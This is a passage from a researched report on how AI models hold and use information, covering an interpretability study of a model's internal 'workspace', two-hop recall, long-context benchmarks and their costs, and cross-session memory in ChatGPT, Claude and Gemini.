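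2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in a thousand texts. The effects that depend on one particular text mostly cancel out, which leaves the effect that the change usually has.
3. Multiply a vector *h* from layer ℓ by this average matrix, J_ℓ, and apply the model's normal last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary: lens(*h*) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ *h*)).
4. Read the highest-scoring words. They name concepts that the vector disposes the model to mention, now or later.

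This gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of vectors that are sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

The lens is designed to find reportable concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties in all, to see whether those concepts also have the other properties that global workspace theory attributes to conscious contents.

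The first was report. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "rugby" made the model name rugby. The researchers then split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, which was much larger. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

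The second was deliberate control. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence while the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Control was imperfect, since telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than not mentioning it at all.

To test internal reasoning, the researchers used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

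Flexible use means many different processes can use the same content. The same swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept was barely present in the lens. One reason may be that the lens has directions only for single vocabulary items, so it can miss concepts the model represents in other ways.

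The last property was selectivity. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its routine handling of Spanish evidently didn't depend on the representation it used to answer questions about the language.

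A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. On questions like the one about the spider, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the directions were removed from enough layers. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer in a passage. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. School mathematics held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the J-space does. The model can read a text and recall single facts without the J-space, but it seems to need it to make further use of an unstated conclusion.

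### How much the workspace holds

About 25 lens directions are active at a typical moment. Many of them are near-synonyms or associates, so this number can't be compared directly with the human limit, which is several times smaller. For example, after reading only the word "shark", the model had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" in its J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked after each word which list words ranked in the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any point, mostly the most recent ones, and that number didn't grow as the list went on. When the words shared a category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

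The model's six and Cowan's four measure different things. The six includes every word that appears at any layer of the workspace, and at a single layer the figure is only one or two. The count also depends on the researchers' cut-off. And the model was only reading, whereas Cowan's subjects were trying to remember. The result for related words looks a little like chunking, since the model seems to have held the category and its members together, as a person might hold "animals" as one item.

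Words that drop out of the J-space remain in the context window, and attention can bring them back at the next token. This probably explains how a model can repeat 50 digits perfectly while holding only a handful of unrelated ideas in a form it can reason with. A person who loses an item from working memory may have no other copy of it.

The researchers also gave the model two tasks at once. It could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had trouble solving a multi-step sum while holding an unrelated concept. How many items the model can hold therefore seems to depend on what it has to do with them, as in people. The lens is also limited as a measure of span, because it might show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not whether the model has connected them or how. Anthropic ran all of these experiments on its own models.

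### Where the comparison with the brain holds

Dehaene and Naccache welcomed these results. They agree that the J-space resembles the brain's workspace in several ways: its contents are reportable, few in number, and available to many other processes, and the model uses them for deliberate reasoning but not for routine work. They find it especially striking that training produced this division without anyone designing it. Both have a stake in the theory they helped develop, but they proposed tests that could have weakened the comparison.

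Dehaene and Naccache had doubts about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model artificial inputs that blended two country names in varying proportions. The early layers reflected the proportions fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the model's activity shifted abruptly to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none choice, but they still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

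The researchers also had doubts about capacity, because they describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that attends to one representation at a time, and 25 contents in the model would have been a large difference. After the word-list experiments, they revised their interpretation to one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all, but noted that the model's limits may still differ from those of humans.

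The brain probably has dedicated neurons for its workspace, whereas a language model's J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The brain also keeps content active through loops between regions. A transformer has no such loops within a pass, although Dehaene and Naccache suggest that its many layers and the sequence of tokens it writes may partly serve the same function.

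In a preliminary experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. Removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. According to the theory, people likewise need conscious access to link two events across a delay.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that all past tokens, however distant, are equally available to a model's attention, whereas no person has such access to the past hour. Tests on long texts can show whether models use this access well.

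### Combining two facts from the weights

The spider question requires the model to combine two facts stored only in its weights without writing down the step between them, which researchers call two-hop recall. The swap to "ant" is good evidence that the model has not simply learned a direct link between webs and the number eight, because such a link would have left the answer at 8. Changing the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than changing the answer did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" as a step toward "8".

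Models are much worse at this with facts they have only recently learned. If a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on the separate facts that A leads to B and B leads to C, the model can often state both facts but still fail to get from A to C. This failure is called the "two-hop curse", and the task has the same structure as the test that healthy rats passed by linking pairs of smells. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work on the problem and notes that a model often retrieves the intermediate item correctly but its later layers don't use it.

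*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces the failure to how fine-tuning stores facts. Fine-tuning on "A leads to B" stores B as an answer to give, but the second step needs B as a subject the model can look something up about. When the new facts were stored in the form the second step needs, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew. If this holds up, the failure comes from how models learn, and a single pass can combine the facts.

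Experiments that train models from scratch are less encouraging. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial set of facts and asked two-hop questions whose intermediate item had never appeared in a two-hop example. A standard transformer and a looped one, which sends its results through its layers again, both answered almost none of them correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed a looped model that passes the intermediate item to the second loop in the form it uses for input words. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly. Like the fine-tuning result, this suggests that the intermediate item has to be in a form the next step can use.

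But those two versions had learned only to predict answers. Language models normally learn to predict every token, and when Zhang and Chen trained their model that way, its accuracy rose and then declined during training. The model could still recall both facts, but it failed at the second step.

Scale improves a model's ability to combine facts, but perhaps slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to follow a link and then retrieve a birth year. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, showed much sign of this skill, and they were only about 50% accurate. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage, so the test may measure how well a model reads its prompt as much as how well it recalls facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly perfectly on questions like the spider one, so a large commercial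 model can do much better on familiar facts, though this doesn't show how well such a model would combine two obscure ones.

Training aimed at the problem also helps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents a method that did about as well on two-hop questions as full written reasoning, and beat other methods without written reasoning by more than 20% when the fine-tuning data contained all the necessary facts. Still, the simplest remedy is for the model to write "spider" in its output, so that the next pass can read the word and retrieve the number of legs. The model then combines the two facts over several passes, much as the doctor weighed ten old cases a few at a time.

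## Testing whether a model uses all of a long context

The simplest way to let a model draw on its past would be to keep all of it in the context window. A medical assistant with three years of charts, messages and passing remarks in its window might not need a separate memory. Windows have grown fast enough to make this worth considering. In *You Exist In The Long Context*, Johnson (2024) recalls that GPT-3, a leading model in 2022, took about 2,000 tokens, and that a version of Google's Gemini took two million two years later. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* now lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, with up to 922,000 for input. Current Claude models take about a million.

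These figures measure how much text a model accepts, which is an upper limit on how much it uses. Tests of actual use differ mainly in how much of the text a model must use to pass.

### Finding a planted sentence

In the best-known test, called the needle in a haystack, a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might put "The patient in bed four is allergic to penicillin" among business essays and ask what the patient in bed four is allergic to. Repeating the test with different text lengths and sentence positions shows where the model fails.

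*Human-Like Lifelong Memory* (Lerma-Torres, 2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve in early long-context models, which used the beginning and end of a text well but often missed much of what lay between. This "lost in the middle" effect has largely disappeared on the simplest tests. CodingFleet (2026), a website that compiles scores from other sources, lists scores of 89% to 99% for three leading models at finding a single planted sentence in a million tokens, which leaves little room for a large drop in the middle.

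A high score shows that the model can retrieve text from any part of its context window when the question and answer share similar wording. It shows little more, since an ordinary word search would also pass. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the planted sentence is unusually easy to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text.

### Finding a sentence that shares no words with the question

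NoLiMa, short for No Literal Matching, is a 2025 test that a model can't pass by searching for the question's words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, but that fact isn't in the text, so the model has to get it from its weights and use it to find the sentence.

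Small models do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering test, both models lost only about ten points over the same range. Both are far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the contrast between the two tests matters more here than the size of the drop.

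A model can also get a NoLiMa question right by luck or from general knowledge. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore adapts the test to require the model to cite the sentence it used. Some versions include a second planted sentence that contradicts general knowledge, which distinguishes a model that uses the text from one that answers from its training.

NoLiMa is closer than the planted-sentence test to the doctor remembering her old patient, because the new chart didn't mention him and was linked to him by meaning. But the question about Dresden indicates that there is something to find and roughly what it is, whereas nobody asked the doctor whether any earlier patient was relevant.

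### Telling near-duplicates apart

A person accumulates many similar experiences. A doctor sees hundreds of rashes, and the one that is useful to recall may differ from the rest in a single detail. The MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test imitates this with a long conversation in which a user asks for many similar pieces of writing. At the end, the model must reproduce one of them, such as the second poem about a particular topic. In the hardest common version, eight of the pieces fit the same description.

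Progress on this test has been very fast. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which attributes its figures to Anthropic. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and gives no comparable scores for Claude or Gemini.

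In MRCR, the prompt specifies which description to match and which copy to return. A harder kind of near-duplicate looks right until the model checks it. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random letter strings, totalling about 128,000 tokens, and asked for the only run of five in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each an alphabetical run of five with one neighbouring pair swapped. They also built versions from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, with longer target runs.

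| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Random strings, decoys close to the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49% | 36% | 11% |
| Real documents, decoys close to the target | 93% | 68% | 56% |

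Several things make the fall from 97% to 1% less startling. Jain and Velingker limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. When they raised the limit to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score without decoys rose from 62% to 92%. Scores on the harder versions also improved with a higher limit, but never caught up. The decoys also did much less harm in real documents. Decoys close to the target probably helped the model find it, since a cluster of nearly sorted words stands out from the rest of the list. The recovery to 98% therefore doesn't mean that the model had become good at rejecting decoys spread over a long text.

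The same experiments suggest that token counts are a poor measure of difficulty. When the strings were shorter, 60,000 fit into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 then had more than twice as many to check, and its score dropped from 92% to 10%.

### Adding up evidence from the whole text

In all of these tests the answer sits in one small part of the text, whereas a question like "Have rashes become more common among my patients since March?" requires combining information from across the text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of such questions. One half of the benchmark strings together thousands of short items, such as text messages or app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the items silently into categories, such as spam and not spam, and then say which category is more common, how often a certain user appears in it, or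 whether the balance changed after a given date. Each item is easy to classify on its own. For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count off by one scores 0.75 and a count off by five scores 0.24.

The other half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons on a long-running show, with questions about dice rolls and spells. Fans of the show had already counted the rolls and spells by hand and checked one another's work. That is a reasonable picture of how people handle such questions. They keep a tally as they go through the four-hour episodes instead of estimating the total from memory.

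| Model | Short items, 8,000 tokens | Short items, 128,000 tokens | Transcripts, 55,000 tokens | Transcripts, 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |

Bertsch and colleagues tested which step caused the trouble by labeling every short item with its correct category, so that models only had to pick out the relevant items and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was no larger for longer texts. The difficulty therefore lies mostly in selecting and combining the items.

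Scores also depend partly on how models behave when a task looks too big. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the questions because it used up its output limit while reasoning. GPT-5.2 is very good at MRCR, but it did worse than the older GPT-5 because it attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was right somewhat more often on the questions it attempted. So a model with a near-perfect MRCR score can still do badly on a task that needs the whole text, though this may be as much because it doesn't attempt the questions as because it can't answer them.

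The strongest models of autumn 2026 are newer than any in this table, and their aggregation scores may have risen as sharply as their MRCR scores. OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes only the two MRCR scores for long context. CodingFleet has some evidence from the previous generation: at a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on MRCR but 45.4% on the harder part of Graphwalks, a test in which the model traces paths through a network whose links are scattered throughout the text.

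### What length does by itself

A model might fail on a long text because it can't find what matters or because other material distracts it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out both in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to about 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as successes.

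When essays were added as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Across models and tasks, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%. Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Moving the evidence directly before the question still left losses of up to 20%.

A model that passes the recitation test by repeating the evidence on request might still not use it properly while solving the problem. Du and colleagues addressed this with masking, which stops the model from attending to the filler. The model could then access exactly the same tokens as in the short version, and the only difference was that the position numbers of the evidence and the question were much further apart. On one task, which gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of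 them, Llama's score still dropped from 97% to 47% when the masked filler was 30,000 tokens long. This is strong evidence that length itself hurt that model's performance.

The evidence is weaker for large commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on the sums, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the mathematics. The results for Claude are best excluded because they include identical rows for two different tasks, which looks like a copying error. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The 85% figure, which Lerma-Torres cites as a reason why expanding the window can't produce memory, is the worst case from a small set of older models.

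Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that copy, without the long text. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised the small Mistral 7B model's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only when the model can tell which evidence is relevant, and the harder tests make that difficult.

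### Why models fail on long texts

Diluted attention is one likely cause, since irrelevant tokens take a share of the fixed total even when each of them scores low. Suppose one relevant token has a score of *s* and *n* others all score 0. The relevant token then receives

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If a relevant token has an attention score of 7 and a thousand other tokens each score 0, the relevant token gets 52% of the attention weight. With a million others, it gets 0.1%, and its score would have to rise to 13.8 to get half the weight. The required lead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the context's length, so this dilution doesn't make long contexts impossible. But the model has to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens much more sharply than in a short text.

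Near-duplicates of the target interfere more than random text because their attention scores are also high. If eight decoys each score half a point below the target, the target gets 17% of the weight and the decoys share the other 83%. The fan effect in human memory is similar.

Position also causes problems. Many models encode token order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens also depends on the distance between them. A model may perform badly at distances that were rare in its training, which would explain the masking result. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts these rotations to suit the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Even with the adjustment, the score fell by about half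 between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, so position is probably only part of the explanation.

Training provides few examples of tokens that are very far apart. A text of 8,000 tokens contains 7,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is 7,999 tokens apart. Texts of a million tokens are rare, and in most of them the next word depends on the last page or so, so a model can learn to predict them well without learning to combine information that is far apart. If this is the main cause, better training could help a lot, and the jump in MRCR scores during 2026 suggests that it already has.

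### Three years in a context window

To estimate how large a context window would have to be to hold a person's experience, suppose as a rough assumption that someone reads, hears and thinks 40,000 tokens a day, or about 30,000 words. This count leaves out everything that isn't language, including what the old patient's rash looked like.

The key-value cache would have to store keys and values for all of those tokens. Its size per token is

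2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and each head is a separate set of them within a layer. Llama 3.1 70B, a model with published weights, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, and usually takes 2 bytes for each number. That comes to 327,680 bytes for every token.

| Period | Tokens | Key-value cache | Astra's maximum input |
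|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 40,000 | 13 gigabytes | 4% of it |
| One month | 1.2 million | 393 gigabytes | 1.3 times |
| Three years | 44 million | 14.4 terabytes | 48 times |
| Eighty years | 1.17 billion | 383 terabytes | about 1,270 times |

Astra's window would hold 23 days. Three years in Llama's format would fill the fast memory of an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with about 14 terabytes, and leave no room for the model's weights. The whole rack would serve one person. Llama 3.1 accepts only 128,000 tokens, so this calculation covers storage and does not test whether the model could use that much context. Newer models often compress their keys and values and may need far less memory, and hardware memory keeps growing, so an amount that fills a rack now might be affordable within a few years.

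Processing costs more than storage. Each token must be compared with every earlier one, so reading 44 million tokens from scratch takes about 1,900 times as many comparisons as reading one million. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list, input costs $10 per million tokens, and twice that for requests above 272,000 tokens. If the doubled rate applied to a window of 44 million, the first question about the past three years would cost $880. Later questions could reuse the cache at a tenth of the price, or $88 each. Lerma-Torres lists a cheaper model at $0.30 per million tokens in early 2026, which would reduce the cost of the first question to about $13.

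### Ways to avoid reading everything

Developers have three main ways to cut these costs, and each one gives up something that matters for breadth.

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, such as its neighbours and a few thousand others that a quick preliminary score selects. This saves most of the computation, though the full cache usually has to stay in memory in case a later token needs it. The risk is that the preliminary score will miss something relevant, because it is calculated with little computation and before the model has worked out what the problem is about. An old case with an obvious resemblance would probably be selected, but the errand to collect the mother's tablets might not be.

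Recurrent layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state that the model updates as it processes the text, so memory use doesn't increase with the text's length. But a fixed number of values can't preserve an unlimited text word for word, so the model loses exact recall. In Titans, a Google design, the state is itself a small network that changes most when the input is surprising. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a fine-tuned version was over 90% accurate on BABILong at a million tokens, and that its successor, Hope, matched that at ten million. However, transformers with ordinary attention still did better than Hope in needle-in-a-haystack tests. BABILong may also suit this kind of memory especially well, because it hides short factual statements in old novels, where they are bound to be surprising. An important detail in a patient's history, by contrast,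 can look ordinary when it first appears. The models were also small, with at most 1.3 billion weights when trained from scratch.

The remaining approach is to divide the text among separate calls to the model. Each sub-call returns a short written result, and the main call combines the results or makes further sub-calls. Context-Folding trains a model to manage this process itself and, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, needs an active context about ten times smaller. This method is clearly right for some tasks. For example, Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass the half of their benchmark made of short items by having a model label each item separately and then adding up the labels.

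The transcripts are harder to divide, because a later remark can revise an earlier event. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a code tool instead of the full transcript, and let it take up to five steps, its score fell by 16 to 18 points. That was a simple system, and a better one might close the gap. But every sub-call needs instructions about what to look for. If two facts in different parts seem important only when seen together, both sub-calls may leave them out. A system could guard against this by reading every pair of parts together. For three years of experience, with parts half the size of Astra's maximum input, that would take about 4,560 calls and cost roughly $84,000 at full price.

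### Whether a large enough window would suffice

The argument for relying on the context window is that it requires no new kind of memory. Models already learn from their context, and can pick up a notation or a writing style from a few examples. If a model could do this over 44 million tokens, it might work in a job for three years and have all of that experience available without any change to its weights. Those 44 million tokens are only 48 times what Astra accepts, and context windows grew a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024.

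Johnson describes what this could look like. He uploaded the manuscript of a history book he hadn't yet published and asked Gemini where he had hinted at a future event while withholding information about it. Gemini picked out a passage in the preface about a suitcase in the basement of the New York police headquarters and a faint ticking sound, and linked it to a bombing two hundred pages later. A keyword search would not have made that connection. But this is one impressive answer rather than a measurement, and Johnson helped develop a Google product that depends on long contexts.

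Both sides of this argument compare language models to Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953 but could still hold a conversation and recall his childhood. Johnson makes the comparison with GPT-3 and credits longer context windows with reversing the condition. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that current models still have an extreme form of it, because nothing passes from the context into the weights. On this view, a longer window lets the conversation run longer before everything in it is lost. The paper also suggests that learning in context mostly recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. That is plausible but hard to test, and the distinction might not matter in practice if the conversation is long enough.

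A more serious objection is that, although a larger context window gives a model more text to draw on, there is no sign that it lets the model reason with more things at once. Claude's internal workspace held only about six unrelated words at a time, however long the list was. The results on near-duplicates and aggregation fit this, since models do very well when a question leads them to one place in the text and much worse when they have to compare or combine many places. People have a similar limit, which the fans with tally sheets got around by writing things down, and a model can do the same if it has enough room to write.

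OpenAI doesn't seem to be relying on the window alone. In its coding product, Astra can keep notes and search earlier context windows once the current one is full. When a question specifies what to look for, a model with a window of several years would probably find it in its past better than any person could, if developers can pay for a window that long. It is much less certain that the model would also bring up an old case nobody had asked about. In all these tests, someone asks the model a question, and even the longest text, at ten million tokens, would cover only about eight months of the doctor's life.

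## Testing memory that carries over from one task to the next

Even the longest context window would hold only months of a person's life, so AI products keep most of a user's history outside the model and copy small parts back into the context window. The size of this store is a poor measure of reach, because a system could keep every conversation for decades and still fail to retrieve the relevant one while the user is busy with something else.

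### From a message to a memory

Suppose an office manager uses one assistant for everything from purchasing to birthday cards. In March she tells it, "Priya approves anything over €5,000, so check with her before you order." For this to affect an order in July, five things have to happen:

1. Something writes the memory. The assistant may save the instruction during the chat, or a separate program may read the transcript later and extract facts from it. Bian, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RealMem*, use one program to extract facts and another to pick out meetings and deadlines.
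2. The software indexes the new entry, usually by computing an embedding, which is a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. It compares the entry with older ones, merges duplicates and, in some systems, replaces whatever the new entry contradicts.
4. In July, something triggers retrieval. Some systems search at every turn, some load a short summary into every chat, and some give the model a search tool and let it decide when to use it.
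5. The software pastes the best matches into the context window as ordinary text, and the model reads them along with the request.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a loop in which the system retrieves from memory before each action and updates its memory after each task. The instruction about Priya can get lost or distorted at any point in the loop, and the model usually can't tell because it sees only the retrieved text.

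### What different stores preserve

Embedding search stores the original text in pieces, with the exact wording intact, and ranks the pieces by how similar they are to the request. But similar text isn't always relevant. A request to order laptops resembles the March instruction about purchases, but not a message from June that mentions Priya's new job in recruitment.

A graph store breaks text into people, things and the links between them, such as "Priya – approves – purchases over €5,000". Some designs put dates on the links. A system that follows the links from Priya can reach her new job even though the June message wasn't about purchasing. But this works only if the program that builds the graph recorded the job, and that program may drop anything that doesn't fit its categories.

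Other systems let the model write its own notes. These notes can hold lessons as well as facts, such as "this supplier's website rejects orders with two delivery addresses", which makes them the closest thing to learning without changing the model's weights. But the model has to predict what will matter later.

Compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary, has the same weakness, but more severely. Each summary becomes part of the material for the next, so losses compound. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten. In practice the chances vary, because the model keeps what the current job seems to need. In a long purchasing job, the approval rule would probably survive and a passing remark about Priya's career probably wouldn't. Compaction therefore helps a system finish a long task but does little to help it use information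 from one task in another. A system can recover a lost detail if it also keeps the full transcript, as Astra can in OpenAI's coding product, but it needs some sign that there is something to look for.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it mostly saved things after a strong cue such as "remember that I'm travelling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a newer system in which a background process reads many past chats and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. After the trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a memory summary, though OpenAI notes that the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

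Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for ChatGPT's memory. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains, but about a quarter of the answers that depended on the passage of time were still wrong.

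Claude saves memories as separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users on paid plans can also ask it to search old conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic still kept each project's memory separate from everything else. Claude can now use general memories inside a project and project memories in ordinary chats, unless the user turns this off, but it still can't use one project's memories in another. Cowork, a product for handing over whole tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. The programming tool Claude Code does not, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*.

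Gemini users can type facts into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember them during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini can also use past chats without a reminder. Google offered this to subscribers first. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google had begun extending it to free users outside Europe. Users can also choose to connect other Google apps. The voice version, Gemini Live, got access to past chats only in mid-2026, according to Android Authority.

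All three companies now offer memory that mostly carries over from one task to the next. Product boundaries, privacy rules and decisions about what to save still limit it. Claude, for example, doesn't store health matters unless the user opts in, so it might never have saved the doctor's errand to collect her mother's tablets. A missing memory therefore doesn't always mean the memory system is weak.

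### Why five memories are harder than one

In July the manager writes, "Please order laptops for the twelve new starters." A good response might depend on five stored items: the approval rule, Priya's change of job, the preferred supplier, a complaint about that supplier's last delivery, and the date the new staff begin. If the system retrieves each item independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *k* of them is

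P(all *k*) = pᵏ

| Chance of retrieving each item | One item needed | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A system that finds nine out of ten memories would have all five items it needs for this order only 59% of the time. To have all five 90% of the time, it would need to find each one 97.9% of the time.

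Real retrievals are not independent, which can help or hurt. If two facts came up in the same conversation and the system retrieves whole conversations, finding one brings back the other. This may partly explain why *MemOps* (2026), a test of how systems handle changing information, found that searching by whole session worked substantially better than searching by single turn. But a search tends to miss the items that look least like the request, and repeating it with the same words will miss them again.

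Suppose a system's first search retrieves each of the four items about the order 90% of the time, but retrieves Priya's change of job only 10% of the time, because the manager mentioned it while asking for help with a farewell card. The search then retrieves all five in only 7% of cases (0.9⁴ × 0.1). A system can do much better if it reads its first results and searches again. The approval rule contains Priya's name, and a search for "Priya" might find the farewell card request 90% of the time, which would raise the chance of retrieving all five items to about 60%.

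Human recall works more like the repeated search, since each memory that comes to mind can cue the next. The doctor didn't have to decide to search again, whereas a model usually does. Chains of cues can fail in both people and models. For example, if the first search misses the approval rule, there is no cue leading to Priya.

### Tests that ask about the past

LongMemEval is a widely used test of memory across sessions. It has 500 questions in six categories about a user's earlier chats with an assistant, and the relevant remarks are scattered among many unrelated ones. According to Bian and colleagues, answers require up to six stored items, and all the questions come after the last session.

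The best scores are now very high. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% for its own system, 94.9% for its nearest rival and 71.2% for Zep, an older graph-based system. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a 27-billion-parameter model running locally. Developers produced these scores themselves, and results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best of several memory systems scored 58% with one smaller model and 66% with another. With the second model, putting the whole history in the context window scored slightly higher than any memory system. *Agent Zero Memory* argues that the memory system matters more than the model, because eight models using its system scored within 3.4 points of one another. That may be true only of sufficiently capable models.

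Searching twice seems to help here too. In *Memory Tax* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 82 of 100 LongMemEval questions correctly after one round of retrieval and 90 after two. Two systems trained to manage their own memories scored 78 and 79, and took more than three days to build their stores, compared with about seven minutes for the simple search. With only 100 questions these differences are rough, but they suggest that a quickly built store searched twice can match or beat a much more elaborate one.

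A LongMemEval question makes it clear that something in the past is relevant. Bian and colleagues wanted questions that come up naturally in the middle of a project. They used language models to generate more than 2,000 dialogues in eleven kinds of long project, such as a six-month fitness plan, and mixed sessions from different projects together. A user might ask for the next workout after a conversation about something else, and the assistant has to recall the plan, the schedule and the user's progress.

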